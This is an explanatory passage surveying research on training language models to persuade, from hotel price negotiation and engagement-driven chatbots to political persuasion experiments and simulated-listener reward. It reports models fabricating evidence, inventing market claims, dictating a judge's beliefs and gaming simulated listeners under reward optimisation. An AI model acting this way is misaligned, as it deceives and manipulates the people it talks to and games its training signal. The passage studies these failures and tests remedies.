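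Labels can also come from people watching a conversation. In *Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Language Models with Social Feedback*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a reward model to predict how effective a reply would be in a Reddit conversation, then optimised a language model against it with PPO. The model became funnier and more engaging, while its reasoning ability stayed about the same. Its toxicity and bias also shifted in ways that matched the training signal. Scott and Roberts named their method in *KARMA* (2026) after the points that Reddit users earn from other people's votes. Such votes can reward a reply for entertaining the audience at the expense of the person it answers.

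### Persuading hotels to cut prices

Alibaba's travel platform Fliggy trained a language model to negotiate with hotel managers for lower room prices. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the training method, Reward-Enhanced Policy Optimization (REPO). For each room, the agent has a target price and a higher price it can accept. It states its purpose, explains the benefits of a price cut, asks for the hotel's lowest offer and tries to persuade the manager at most twice before ending the call.

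Three sources contribute to the reward. A reward model learned persuasive style from 6,632 preference samples, many of them prepared by people who do this job. An AI judge deducts points for breaking rules, such as 5 for ignoring a manager's anger, 20 for offering more than the acceptable price and 30 for treating silence as consent. Programmed checks catch faults such as mixed languages and repeated phrases. The software adds the last two together, limits the sum $E$ to between −100 and 100, and uses it to adjust the reward model's score, which amounts to:

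$$R_{\text{total}}=R_{\text{model}}+|R_{\text{model}}|\,\frac{E}{100}$$

If the reward model gives a reply 2 points and the judge deducts 30% for treating silence as consent, the total is 1.4. PPO may still discourage the reply if the policy usually earns more than that. But deductions can only shrink a positive score, never make it negative, so style remains the main source of reward.

REPO optimises a prediction of what experienced negotiators consider persuasive. The developers never trained the agent on whether hotels agreed. Because the reward applies to each reply, they also did not have to work out which turn led to an agreed price.

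The researchers applied REPO to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with no KL penalty. Three specialists rated its replies in 30 real conversations on a five-point scale. REPO averaged 4.63, compared with 3.43 for the original model, 3.80 after DPO and 4.30 after GRPO. Standard PPO scored 3.33, but a difference of 0.1 from the original model is too small to mean much across 30 conversations. On 45 conversations chosen because an earlier model had failed in them, REPO fixed 93 per cent of the failures, the same share as supervised fine-tuning and DPO. It did this without introducing another problem in 76 per cent of cases, compared with 31 per cent for supervised fine-tuning and 40 per cent for DPO.

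All of these figures come from judgements of the dialogue. Zhuang and colleagues report no agreed prices, bookings or later complaints, so their results don't show that REPO persuaded more hotels.

The training data may also have rewarded unsupported claims. The agent's instructions prohibit inventing information and state that it knows only the current and target prices. Yet in one preference pair, the chosen reply claims that nearby hotels are lowering their prices, while the rejected reply asks for the new price. After training, the agent told an e-sports hotel that several competitors had already cut their prices, which the researchers present as a skill that surpasses the human-written answer. The judge's published rules contain no deduction for false claims about the market. The published prompts are edited, so the agent may have had evidence that they omit. If it didn't, training with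 the reward model taught it to make up a reason, because people found replies with reasons more persuasive.

### Evidence about commercial chatbots

Chai and Meta have both published evidence that they used engagement to train or select the replies of commercial social chatbots, which people use largely for entertainment or companionship. This doesn't show that developers of general assistants do the same. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that OpenAI added to GPT-4o's reward in 2025 measure approval of a reply, not time spent.

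A chatbot's habits are weak evidence of the reward it was trained on. A chatbot that ends every reply with a question may have been rewarded for longer chats, but it may also have learned the habit from demonstrations that ended that way or from raters who found the question polite.

Engagement can also shape an assistant even when it isn't part of the reward. Suppose a company trains eight versions on raters' preferences alone, then releases the one people spend the most time using in an A/B test. This is best-of-n selection applied to whole models, and repeating it with each release could gradually favour whatever keeps people talking.

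## Imitation and reward models compared in political persuasion

Chai and Meta measured how long people kept chatting, and Fliggy's specialists rated how persuasive a negotiator sounded. Researchers can measure political persuasion more directly by asking people for their opinion before and after a conversation, and they can train models on the answers. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained models on such answers both by imitation and with a reward model, then tested them on new participants.

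### Measuring a changed opinion

The researchers ran three experiments in which adults in the United Kingdom talked by text with one of 19 language models. Each participant first rated a policy, such as cutting the country's carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. The rating was the average of their answers to three questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The model, which was instructed not to reveal that it was trying to persuade, then argued for the policy over two to ten turns. Afterward, the participant answered the same questions. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

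A control group answered the questions without a persuasive conversation, because some people give a different answer the second time even if nobody tries to persuade them. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final opinion, in percentage points, between people who talked to a model and the control group. If people who talked to a model average 57 and the control group averages 50, the effect is 7 points.

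The published total of 76,977 participants counts people once for each experiment they joined, and the number of different people was 42,357. They discussed 707 policies, balanced between left-wing and right-wing positions. The participants all came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so they weren't a representative sample of the country, but weighting the results by age, sex and education made little difference.

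Conversations persuaded people more than a single message did. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.6.

### Copying persuasive dialogues or choosing persuasive replies

Hackenburg and colleagues directly compared imitation with a reward model using two open models, the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. They had first fine-tuned both on 100,000 ordinary conversations, which taught the models to hold a dialogue but not to persuade.

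For imitation, the researchers fine-tuned the Llama models on 9,270 of the most persuasive dialogues from their first experiment. For the reward model, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how far the participant's opinion would move. At each turn, the Llama model generated 12 replies, and the system used the one the reward model scored highest (best-of-n). The researchers tested each Llama model with neither method, with each method alone and with both. The table gives the persuasive effect in percentage points.

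| | Neither | Imitation | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |

Across the two models, the reward model added 2.32 points to a starting effect of 7.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.89 to 2.75). Imitation added 0.26 points (−0.17 to 0.69), so its true gain could be zero and is unlikely to be as large as one point.

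Noise in the choice of demonstrations could explain why imitation did so little. Each dialogue involved only one participant, so a large change of opinion may mean that the argument was good or that this person was easy to persuade. Suppose differences between participants produce a standard deviation of 20 points in opinion change, and real differences between dialogues produce a standard deviation of only 2. The top sixth of dialogues would then beat the average by about 30 points in the recorded data. But only a hundredth of the variance comes from the dialogues, so their real advantage would be about 0.3 points, and a model that copied them perfectly would gain no more than that.

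A reward model learns from the same noisy results, but it can average them over thousands of conversations, including the ones that failed. If arguments of a certain kind usually move people a little further, the model can learn this even though no single conversation proves it. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this explanation. They could test it by choosing demonstrations based on the reward model's predictions instead of the recorded changes. If noise was the problem, imitation should then work better.

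The two methods also had unequal resources. The reward model was trained on six times as many conversations as the imitation stage, and the system that used it wrote 12 replies for every one it sent. GPT-4o, which scored the replies, was also much stronger than the smaller Llama model. The researchers did not train a policy against the reward model, so the experiment compares imitation with selection and does not show what reinforcement learning would have added.

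With the reward model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.5 in the same experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems this way. But their small system relied on a large model, a fine-tuned GPT-4o, to score 12 replies at every turn. Replacing it would require a smaller model that predicts opinion change equally well, and tens of thousands of recorded conversations to train that model.

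The reward model added less to commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively. It made no difference on average in the second experiment (−0.08 points). In the third, where it chose among 20 replies, it added 0.80 points on average, with gains ranging from 0.3 points for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 1.3 for GPT-4.5. Combining the two experiments gives a gain of 0.63 points over a starting effect of 9.8 points.

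The researchers suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to choose from. The arithmetic of best-of-n supports this. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 12 replies lies about 1.63 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 20 about 1.87. Halving the spread of the replies therefore reduces this gain by far more than eight extra replies increase it. The procedure also compared only replies written under the same instructions, and the researchers expect a reward model would do better if it also chose between different strategies.

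### A study in which imitation helped

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They randomly divided 835 Americans into five groups, and each person read texts on ten political questions, such as whether Puerto Rico should become a state. One group read neutral texts. The others read arguments tailored to their profiles, written by GPT-4 or one of three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose refusals had been removed.

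The three versions came from successive stages of training. The first had learned from pages on conspiracy websites. The researchers then fine-tuned it on a collection of claims and arguments from Anthropic to make the second version, and applied identity preference optimisation (IPO) to that one to make the third. IPO is a variant of DPO, and each training pair here contained two arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed readers' ratings more than the other. For a preferred argument $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, its loss is:

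$$L=\left(\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\rho(y_w\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\rho(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log ratios grows, while IPO's loss is lowest when the gap equals $1/(2\tau)$. With τ = 0.5, this target is 1, so a gap of 1 gives a loss of 0. A gap of 3 gives a loss of 4, and training shrinks it toward 1.

| What people read | Average change of opinion |
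|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Llama, conspiracy websites only | 0.103 |
| Llama, then imitation of arguments | 0.178 |
| Llama, then IPO as well | 0.185 |

Imitating arguments raised the average change by 0.076 on the study's scale, a fairly small effect (*d* = 0.30, where *d* is the increase divided by the standard deviation of the changes). IPO added only 0.007 (*d* = 0.03).

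The evidence for the first result is much stronger than that for the second. Dalmiere and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two methods work equally well. The averages and standard deviations they report imply a 95 per cent interval of about −0.05 to 0.06 for IPO's gain. The top of that range is more than three-quarters of the gain from imitation, so the experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit.

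The result for GPT-4 is also puzzling, because the model was told to persuade and was given the reader's age, politics and values, yet its texts changed opinions no more than neutral ones did. In the British experiments, by contrast, a single message from GPT-4o moved people by 6 points. In a supplementary analysis that adjusted for people's starting opinions, GPT-4 was more persuasive than neutral text by 0.10 to 0.15, and IPO was less persuasive than imitation alone. Those estimates are hard to reconcile with the group averages, and the researchers had not registered the analysis in advance.

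The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the comparison.

| | Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Dalmiere and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 27,605 responses in the experiment that compared the methods | 835 people |
| Format | Live conversation about one policy | Fixed texts on ten questions |
| Starting model | Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, trained for ordinary conversation | Llama 3.1 8B with refusals removed, trained on conspiracy websites |
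| Demonstrations | Dialogues that had changed opinions most | Claims paired with arguments |
| Use of measured persuasion | A reward model chose among 12 replies at each turn | IPO changed the model's weights, using stored pairs |
| Gain from imitation | 0.26 points, not significant | *d* = 0.30 |
| Gain from measured persuasion | 2.32 points | *d* = 0.03, not significant |

Differences between the starting models probably explain much of the disagreement about imitation. The Llama models in the British study could already argue for a policy when instructed to, and moved people by 7.3 points before any persuasion training. Dalmiere and colleagues' model had most recently learned to continue conspiracy pages, so examples of a claim followed by a clear argument could teach it a form of writing it didn't reliably produce. Some of the gain may have come from undoing the effect of the conspiracy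 pages. Fine-tuning an ordinary Llama model on the same arguments would have shown how much, but the study didn't include that test.

Several factors could explain the difference between the reward model and IPO. The reward model scored new replies based on what the participant had just written. IPO learned from stored pairs taken from the same collection used in the imitation stage, and the reader could not reply. The British study is much stronger evidence about conversation because it was larger and conducted live. Dalmiere and colleagues' study mainly adds that imitation can make a model more persuasive when the starting model is poor at the task.

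### Model size, personal details and instructions

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured how much other changes to a system matter.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Reward model for persuasion, Llama models | 2.32 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
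| Ten times as much computation in pretraining | 1.59 |
| Reward model for persuasion, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Imitation of persuasive dialogues, Llama models | 0.26 |

Among models that the researchers fine-tuned identically, larger ones were more persuasive, with a gain of 1.83 points for each tenfold increase in pretraining computation. The researchers found no clear relationship among commercial models, because each company uses its own post-training. In the comparison of methods, the larger Llama model had taken about 50 times as much computation to pretrain as the smaller one but was only 1.7 points more persuasive. Using the reward model with the smaller one made it 3.0 points more persuasive.

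The largest gain in the table was between two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers estimate that both are the same size, so OpenAI's post-training probably made the newer one more persuasive. Outsiders can't examine that training, so the researchers could not tell what had changed or whether OpenAI had intended this effect.

Personal information increased persuasion by no more than one point, and the researchers tried supplying it in three ways. They put the participant's opinion and reasons in the instructions, fine-tuned models on dialogues that included these details along with age, education and party, and gave the same fuller set of details to the reward model. These results are weak support for the fear that AI persuasion depends on tailoring arguments to each voter, though a system that knew someone's history over months might do better.

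The choice of instructions mattered more. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could had an effect of 8.34 points, compared with 10.60 for those told to lead with new facts and evidence. Appealing to the participant's moral values did worse than the plain instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views at length. Human campaigners use both techniques.

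Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same information instructions as the British study with newer models, but could not reproduce the advantage of facts and evidence. In two experiments with 19,145 participants, the models argued about the American minimum wage and university fees for illegal immigrants. The table gives the percentage-point increase in the share of people who took the chatbot's side in the first experiment.

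| | Plain instructions | Information instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the information instructions make Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT substantially less so. But each figure in this experiment has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so only the fall for GPT-4.1 is clear. Newer models may already fill their arguments with evidence when told simply to persuade, so the instructions would add little, but that wouldn't explain why GPT-4.1 became less persuasive. Finding out how persuasive a model can be therefore requires trying several sets of instructions on that model.

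The same experiment compared the chatbots with ordinary campaigning. On immigration, the chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 points, and a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. The conversations took much longer than the video, so the result doesn't show which is more persuasive per minute.

### Information density

Hackenburg and colleagues looked for a feature that the more persuasive systems shared. They had GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages.

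Instructions that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.30 points for each additional claim. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use evidence and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across all the conditions, information density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect that the researchers could attribute to the conditions, and for 75 per cent among commercial models.

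Density explains less of the reward model's effect. Choosing among 12 replies added only 1.15 claims per conversation for the Llama models. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. The reward model must also have selected for something other than the number of claims, perhaps more relevant facts or better answers to what the participant had just said. The 0.30 figure comes from comparing instructions and might not apply to selected replies, but it would have to be nearly seven times as large to explain the whole gain.

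A contest between models and skilled people provides stronger evidence that quantity matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) instructed general-purpose models from four companies to provide information, but gave them no additional training. The models and the human persuaders argued for the same ten British policies through the same text interface.

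| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect (points) | The models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI, saw how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasiveness did not clearly improve.

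The researchers then limited the models to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed. The unrestricted models wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, whereas a debater wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the models had to write about 55 words and wait 92 seconds, their lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The number of checkable claims in their conversations fell from about 37 to 12.

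Hackenburg and colleagues take this as evidence that the models are more persuasive because they supply more information. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 per cent of the differences in persuasive effect. Participants also rated the restricted models much lower on argument strength and on how much they learned from them, but only somewhat lower on empathy and enjoyment.

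The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. The coached debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation than before, a 54 per cent increase that implies a total of only about 4.6. The restricted models still made 12 and were no more persuasive. In an analysis that included the restricted models, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than their claim counts predicted, although the interval just includes zero. Skilled people may therefore persuade more with each claim than the models do. The restriction also changed length and speed together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

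The contest's conditions suited the models. Strangers communicated only in writing, and people could not paste in prepared text. Debaters and canvassers normally speak, and a canvasser on a doorstep can see how the listener reacts. But the models' advantage extended to a decision about real money. When asked how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children, people who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional canvassers.

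Most of the change in opinion faded. Among participants who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A reward model trained on answers given straight after a conversation therefore learns to predict a change that mostly won't last. Training on answers from months later would fit a campaign's goal better, but it would take much longer and need far more participants to detect the smaller effect.

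### Persuasion and factual accuracy

A score that predicts only opinion change doesn't penalise false statements. To measure accuracy, Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and counted those above 50 as accurate. The ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of the professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate. The table shows how each method changed the Llama models' conversations.

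| | Reward model | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect (points) | +2.32 | +0.26 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | +1.15 | +0.42 |
| Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) | −2.22 | +4.89 |

The reward model made the Llama models more persuasive but slightly less accurate. Imitation improved their accuracy and barely increased their persuasiveness. Accuracy may have improved because the demonstrations included conversations by the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose claims were more reliable than those of the smaller Llama model.

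Instructions had a larger effect on accuracy than the reward model. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. A model asked for many specific facts may run out of those it can state reliably and start producing less reliable ones.

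Falsehoods could be a by-product of making more claims, so these results don't show that false claims persuade better than true ones. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model that it was free to invent evidence. Compared with the ordinary information instructions, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points, but the persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Across the study's other conditions, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

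Both findings suggest that inaccuracy accompanies persuasion without causing it. However, the test of invented evidence was weak because the instruction barely changed the content. It can't show what would happen if a model fabricated most of its evidence and tailored each invention to the listener. Selecting among 12 ordinary replies doesn't test this either, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning could learn to fabricate evidence.

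Listeners in the 2026 contest showed little sign of punishing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The total number of claims explained 89 per cent of the differences between groups of persuaders, and the number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent. If listeners can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, their changes of opinion contain almost no information about accuracy, and a reward model trained on those changes can't learn to reward accuracy. A developer who wants a truthful persuader has to add a separate reward for accuracy or check the claims before sending them.

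Some of the models in that contest were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so persuading well doesn't require a high rate of error. In the 2025 study, though, the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions, training and personal information were also less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations whose combination it predicted would persuade most. Those conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. They contained 22.5 checkable claims on average, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 per cent in the average conversation. Participants in them therefore read roughly seven inaccurate claims each, rather than about one.

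## Training persuaders on simulated listeners

The conversations used to train Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model took about 8,400 hours of people's time. Developers can save this time by having a second language model play the listener. It reads the persuader's message, replies, and rates its belief in the claim. The change in that rating becomes the persuader's reward.

Suppose the listener gives a claim a probability of 0.10 before the conversation, then 0.30, 0.25 and 0.60 after each of three messages. The persuader's total reward is 0.50. The changes after each message are 0.20, −0.05 and 0.35, so the second message made the listener less convinced, which a survey at the end would miss.

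Unlike a person, a simulated listener can also be reset, so it responds to each attempt in a GRPO group with no memory of the others.

The policy may learn to change the simulated listener's reported beliefs in ways that might not change a person's mind. The listener replaces the reward model, so training can exploit the listener's errors just as it can exploit a reward model's.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used this method to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama played the listener and rated its position on controversial claims on a seven-point scale. Over three rounds of messages, the persuader moved the listener by an average of 0.21 points before training and 0.38 after training with either PPO or GRPO. DeepSeek-R1, which the researchers only prompted, moved the listener by 1.27 points, so training did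 not make up for the small model's limited ability.

### A reward for each turn

Cheng and You rewarded the persuader based on the listener's final position. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) added a reward for every turn. Their listener, Qwen3-14B, plays a character with a hidden reason for resisting, such as a dislike of being told what to do. The persuader, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, has to work out the reason from the conversation. The topics come from healthcare, finance, work, education and personal relationships.

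After each reply, the software copies the conversation and adds three yes-or-no questions to the copy. They ask whether the persuader understands the listener's worries, whether its approach is persuasive, and whether the listener feels more open than before. The software reads the probabilities that the listener model assigns to "yes" and "no", then deletes the copy, so the questions never affect the conversation. For question $k$ after turn $t$, the calculation is:

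$$s_{t,k}=p^{\text{yes}}_{t,k}-p^{\text{no}}_{t,k},\qquad B_t=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}s_{t,k},\qquad r_t=\frac{B_t-B_{t-1}}{2}$$

If the probabilities of "yes" are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, and the remaining probability in each case is on "no", the average $B_t$ is 0.2. If the average was −0.4 a turn earlier, the persuader earns 0.3. Rewarding the change means the persuader gets no credit for a listener who was receptive from the start.

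A persuader could collect these rewards by making the listener feel understood without ever asking for a decision. Liu and colleagues therefore also rewarded the outcome, with 3 points for full acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. They adjusted this total using an AI judge's score for strategy. The table shows how often each version won full acceptance in 120 new scenarios.

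| Reward used in training | Full acceptance |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 24.2% |
| Outcome and judge's score | 35.8% |
| Changes in belief | 19.2% |
| Outcome, judge's score and changes in belief | 52.5% |

Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model that the researchers only prompted, reached 25.8 per cent. The belief reward helped partly because it usually gave GRPO something to learn from when all four attempts at a scenario ended the same way. But doubling its weight cut full acceptance from 52.5 to 30.0 per cent. The resulting persuader moved the listener's belief about as far but got a commitment much less often.

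The best version asked an open question in about 80 per cent of its first messages, then offered detailed plans and asked for a decision. A good human adviser might do the same. But the acceptance rate doesn't measure whether the figures and precedents the persuader cited were true.

### Prosecutors at the Old Bailey

A persuader in an open debate can draw on any fact in the world, so it is hard to tell when it has invented something. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) solved this by giving the persuader a fixed list of evidence from trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had already divided the trial records into separate items of evidence in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*.

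The persuader, a Qwen3 model with 4 or 8 billion parameters, plays the prosecutor and sends three messages to a judge, which can't see the list. Any specific fact the prosecutor presents counts as a fabrication if it is not on the list or in the description of the charge. The judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, reports the probability of guilt after each message. A neutral judge starts at 0.5, and a stubborn one, instructed to demand overwhelming evidence, starts at 0.1.

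Wei and colleagues trained on 1,121 cases, kept 100 for testing, and ran 100 steps of GRPO with this reward:

$$r=\mu_3-\mu_0+0.1\,r_f$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the judge's initial belief in the defendant's guilt, $\mu_3$ is the belief after the third message, and $r_f$ is a score for using the required format. The prosecutor earns the same reward whether its claims are true or false.

With the stubborn judge, the average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. The largest possible shift was 0.90, so a judge told to presume innocence ended up about 96 per cent sure of guilt.

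The number of fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. After training against the stubborn judge, the smaller model fabricated something in nearly every game, compared with 73 per cent of games after training against the neutral judge. Its instructions included "Be honest about what you present". In a case about a sailor's stolen clothes, it cited a handwritten note that was not in the evidence and surveillance video from a pub, although the trial took place before video existed.

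The researchers also checked for 42 persuasion techniques and classed 11 of these as misaligned because the techniques distort facts or put improper pressure on the listener. The number of different misaligned techniques per game rose by more than 25 per cent. In the clothes case, for instance, the prosecutor told the judge that the evidence pushed the probability of guilt above 90 per cent, which the researchers count as dictating the listener's belief.

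The judge's instructions probably encouraged fabrication. They state that any evidence the prosecutor reveals is always true, so a judge that follows them has to accept the surveillance video. The stubborn judge also asks for specific proof, and once the prosecutor has used its best real evidence, the easiest way to supply more is to invent it. A judge that could question a claim or ask to see the video might have made fabrication much less rewarding. People don't always scrutinize claims that carefully, though, since listeners in the British experiments barely distinguished accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

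A language model also counted the fabrications. Human annotators reviewed its verdicts on 30 conversations and agreed with 95 per cent of them. None of these conversations came from the prosecutors trained only to change belief, which fabricated the most, so the review provides little evidence about the accuracy of the counts that matter most here.

After the courtroom training, both models also made substantially more false claims on two tasks that were not part of training, and the larger model's count more than doubled. In one task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist advises a tired patient.

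### Effective techniques and unrecognised fabrications

Wei and colleagues collected 8,800 conversations with the stubborn judge to find out which techniques went with larger shifts. Each of two models argued 100 cases under 44 sets of instructions. One set was the basic prompt, another listed every technique, and the remaining 42 each told the model to use a single technique.

A simple correlation would be misleading because some cases are easy to win and some instructions make any prosecutor more persuasive. The researchers therefore estimated and subtracted the effects of each case and each combination of model and instructions before computing the correlations. The techniques most strongly associated with larger shifts included misrepresenting evidence, telling the judge what to believe and inventing facts. Logical argument and anchoring (setting an early reference point) were also associated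 with larger shifts.

Honest persuasion could therefore earn reward too, but the reward did not favor it. These are correlations from conversations with one listener model, so they don't prove that a fabricated claim caused the judge to change its position.

A fabrication may be a lie or a mistake. To tell which, Wei and colleagues took claims that the models had fabricated before training, midway through it and after it, and asked each version of the model whether the claims were true. They asked either outside the role-play, with the evidence in view, or by replaying the conversation and having the judge interrupt to ask the prosecutor.

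Claims the model fabricated later in training were easier to recognise as false. But on a fixed set of claims, later versions of the model accepted more of them as true, so training had also weakened its ability to spot fabrications. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrications are mistakes, not deliberate deception.

Models made more errors when they answered as the prosecutor. The researchers suggest that pressure increases hallucination, but a model playing a prosecutor might also defend a claim because the role requires it. The questions asked outside the role-play are therefore better evidence that the model failed to recognise its fabrications.

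### Remedies and their cost

Wei and colleagues first tried giving the prosecutor a list of permitted and forbidden techniques. Before any reinforcement learning, the list reduced its use of misaligned techniques by 6.2 per cent in the smaller model and 13.8 per cent in the larger one.

They then added imitation learning, fine-tuning each model on 614 conversations that contained no misaligned techniques. When GPT-5.4 mini wrote the conversations, misaligned techniques fell by 45.1 per cent in the smaller model and 16.4 per cent in the larger one. When the models themselves wrote them, the reductions were 19.2 and 27.2 per cent, respectively.

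These improvements mostly disappeared once the researchers rewarded only belief change, although the models that had copied GPT-5.4 mini kept some of their advantage. In some conversations, the prosecutor correctly listed the forbidden techniques in its written reasoning but still used them in its message to the judge.

Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each misaligned technique that a language model detected, so a prosecutor who raised the judge's belief by 0.2 by inventing a witness would lose 0.1 overall. The table compares 200 steps of this training with 100 steps of rewarding belief change alone. The gains in the first row come from the shifts given earlier.

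| Training | Misaligned techniques per game (4B, 8B) | Gain in belief shift (4B, 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief change alone | up by more than 25% in both | 76%, 132% |
| Guidance and penalties | down 56.7%, 55.3% | 27.3%, 26.0% |
| Guidance, GPT-5.4 mini demonstrations and penalties | down 72.1%, 60.5% | 31.0%, 48.5% |

The combination in the last row worked best, with a balance of persuasion and restraint comparable to that of GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5. If all the gains are measured from the same untrained models, it lost about 60 per cent of the extra persuasion that unrestricted training had produced. Some of that loss is intended, because a prosecutor with a weak case should fail more often without invented evidence.

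Penalties reduced improper pressure more than they reduced distortion, perhaps partly because the penalty depends only on whether a technique appears. After the first fabrication, a prosecutor can invent five more witnesses without further penalty. Penalizing each false claim would remove this loophole, but Wei and colleagues did not test that.

The researchers tested whether a model that is better at recognising fabrications produces fewer of them. Alongside the reinforcement learning, they trained the prosecutor to label claims as true or false. The examples included real evidence with one detail changed, so that the prosecutor could not rely on length or style to find the false claims. The models learned to label claims almost perfectly but still used about as many misaligned techniques as before. Conversely, penalties reduced those techniques without making the models much better at recognising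 fabrications.

The effects of the remedies were similar with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge and in the house and nutrition tasks.

### Competing for customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used a simpler method and found a similar problem. They instructed models to write product descriptions, election statements and social media posts, and to stay truthful. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 characters, who read two versions of each text and chose one. The researchers then fine-tuned the writing models on the winning texts, which is imitation learning with the audience choosing the demonstrations. In another version, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments.

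The table gives the results of the version that included comments. GPT-4o identified the texts containing misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Texts with false or misleading claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen3-8B | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen3-8B | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
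| Elections, Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
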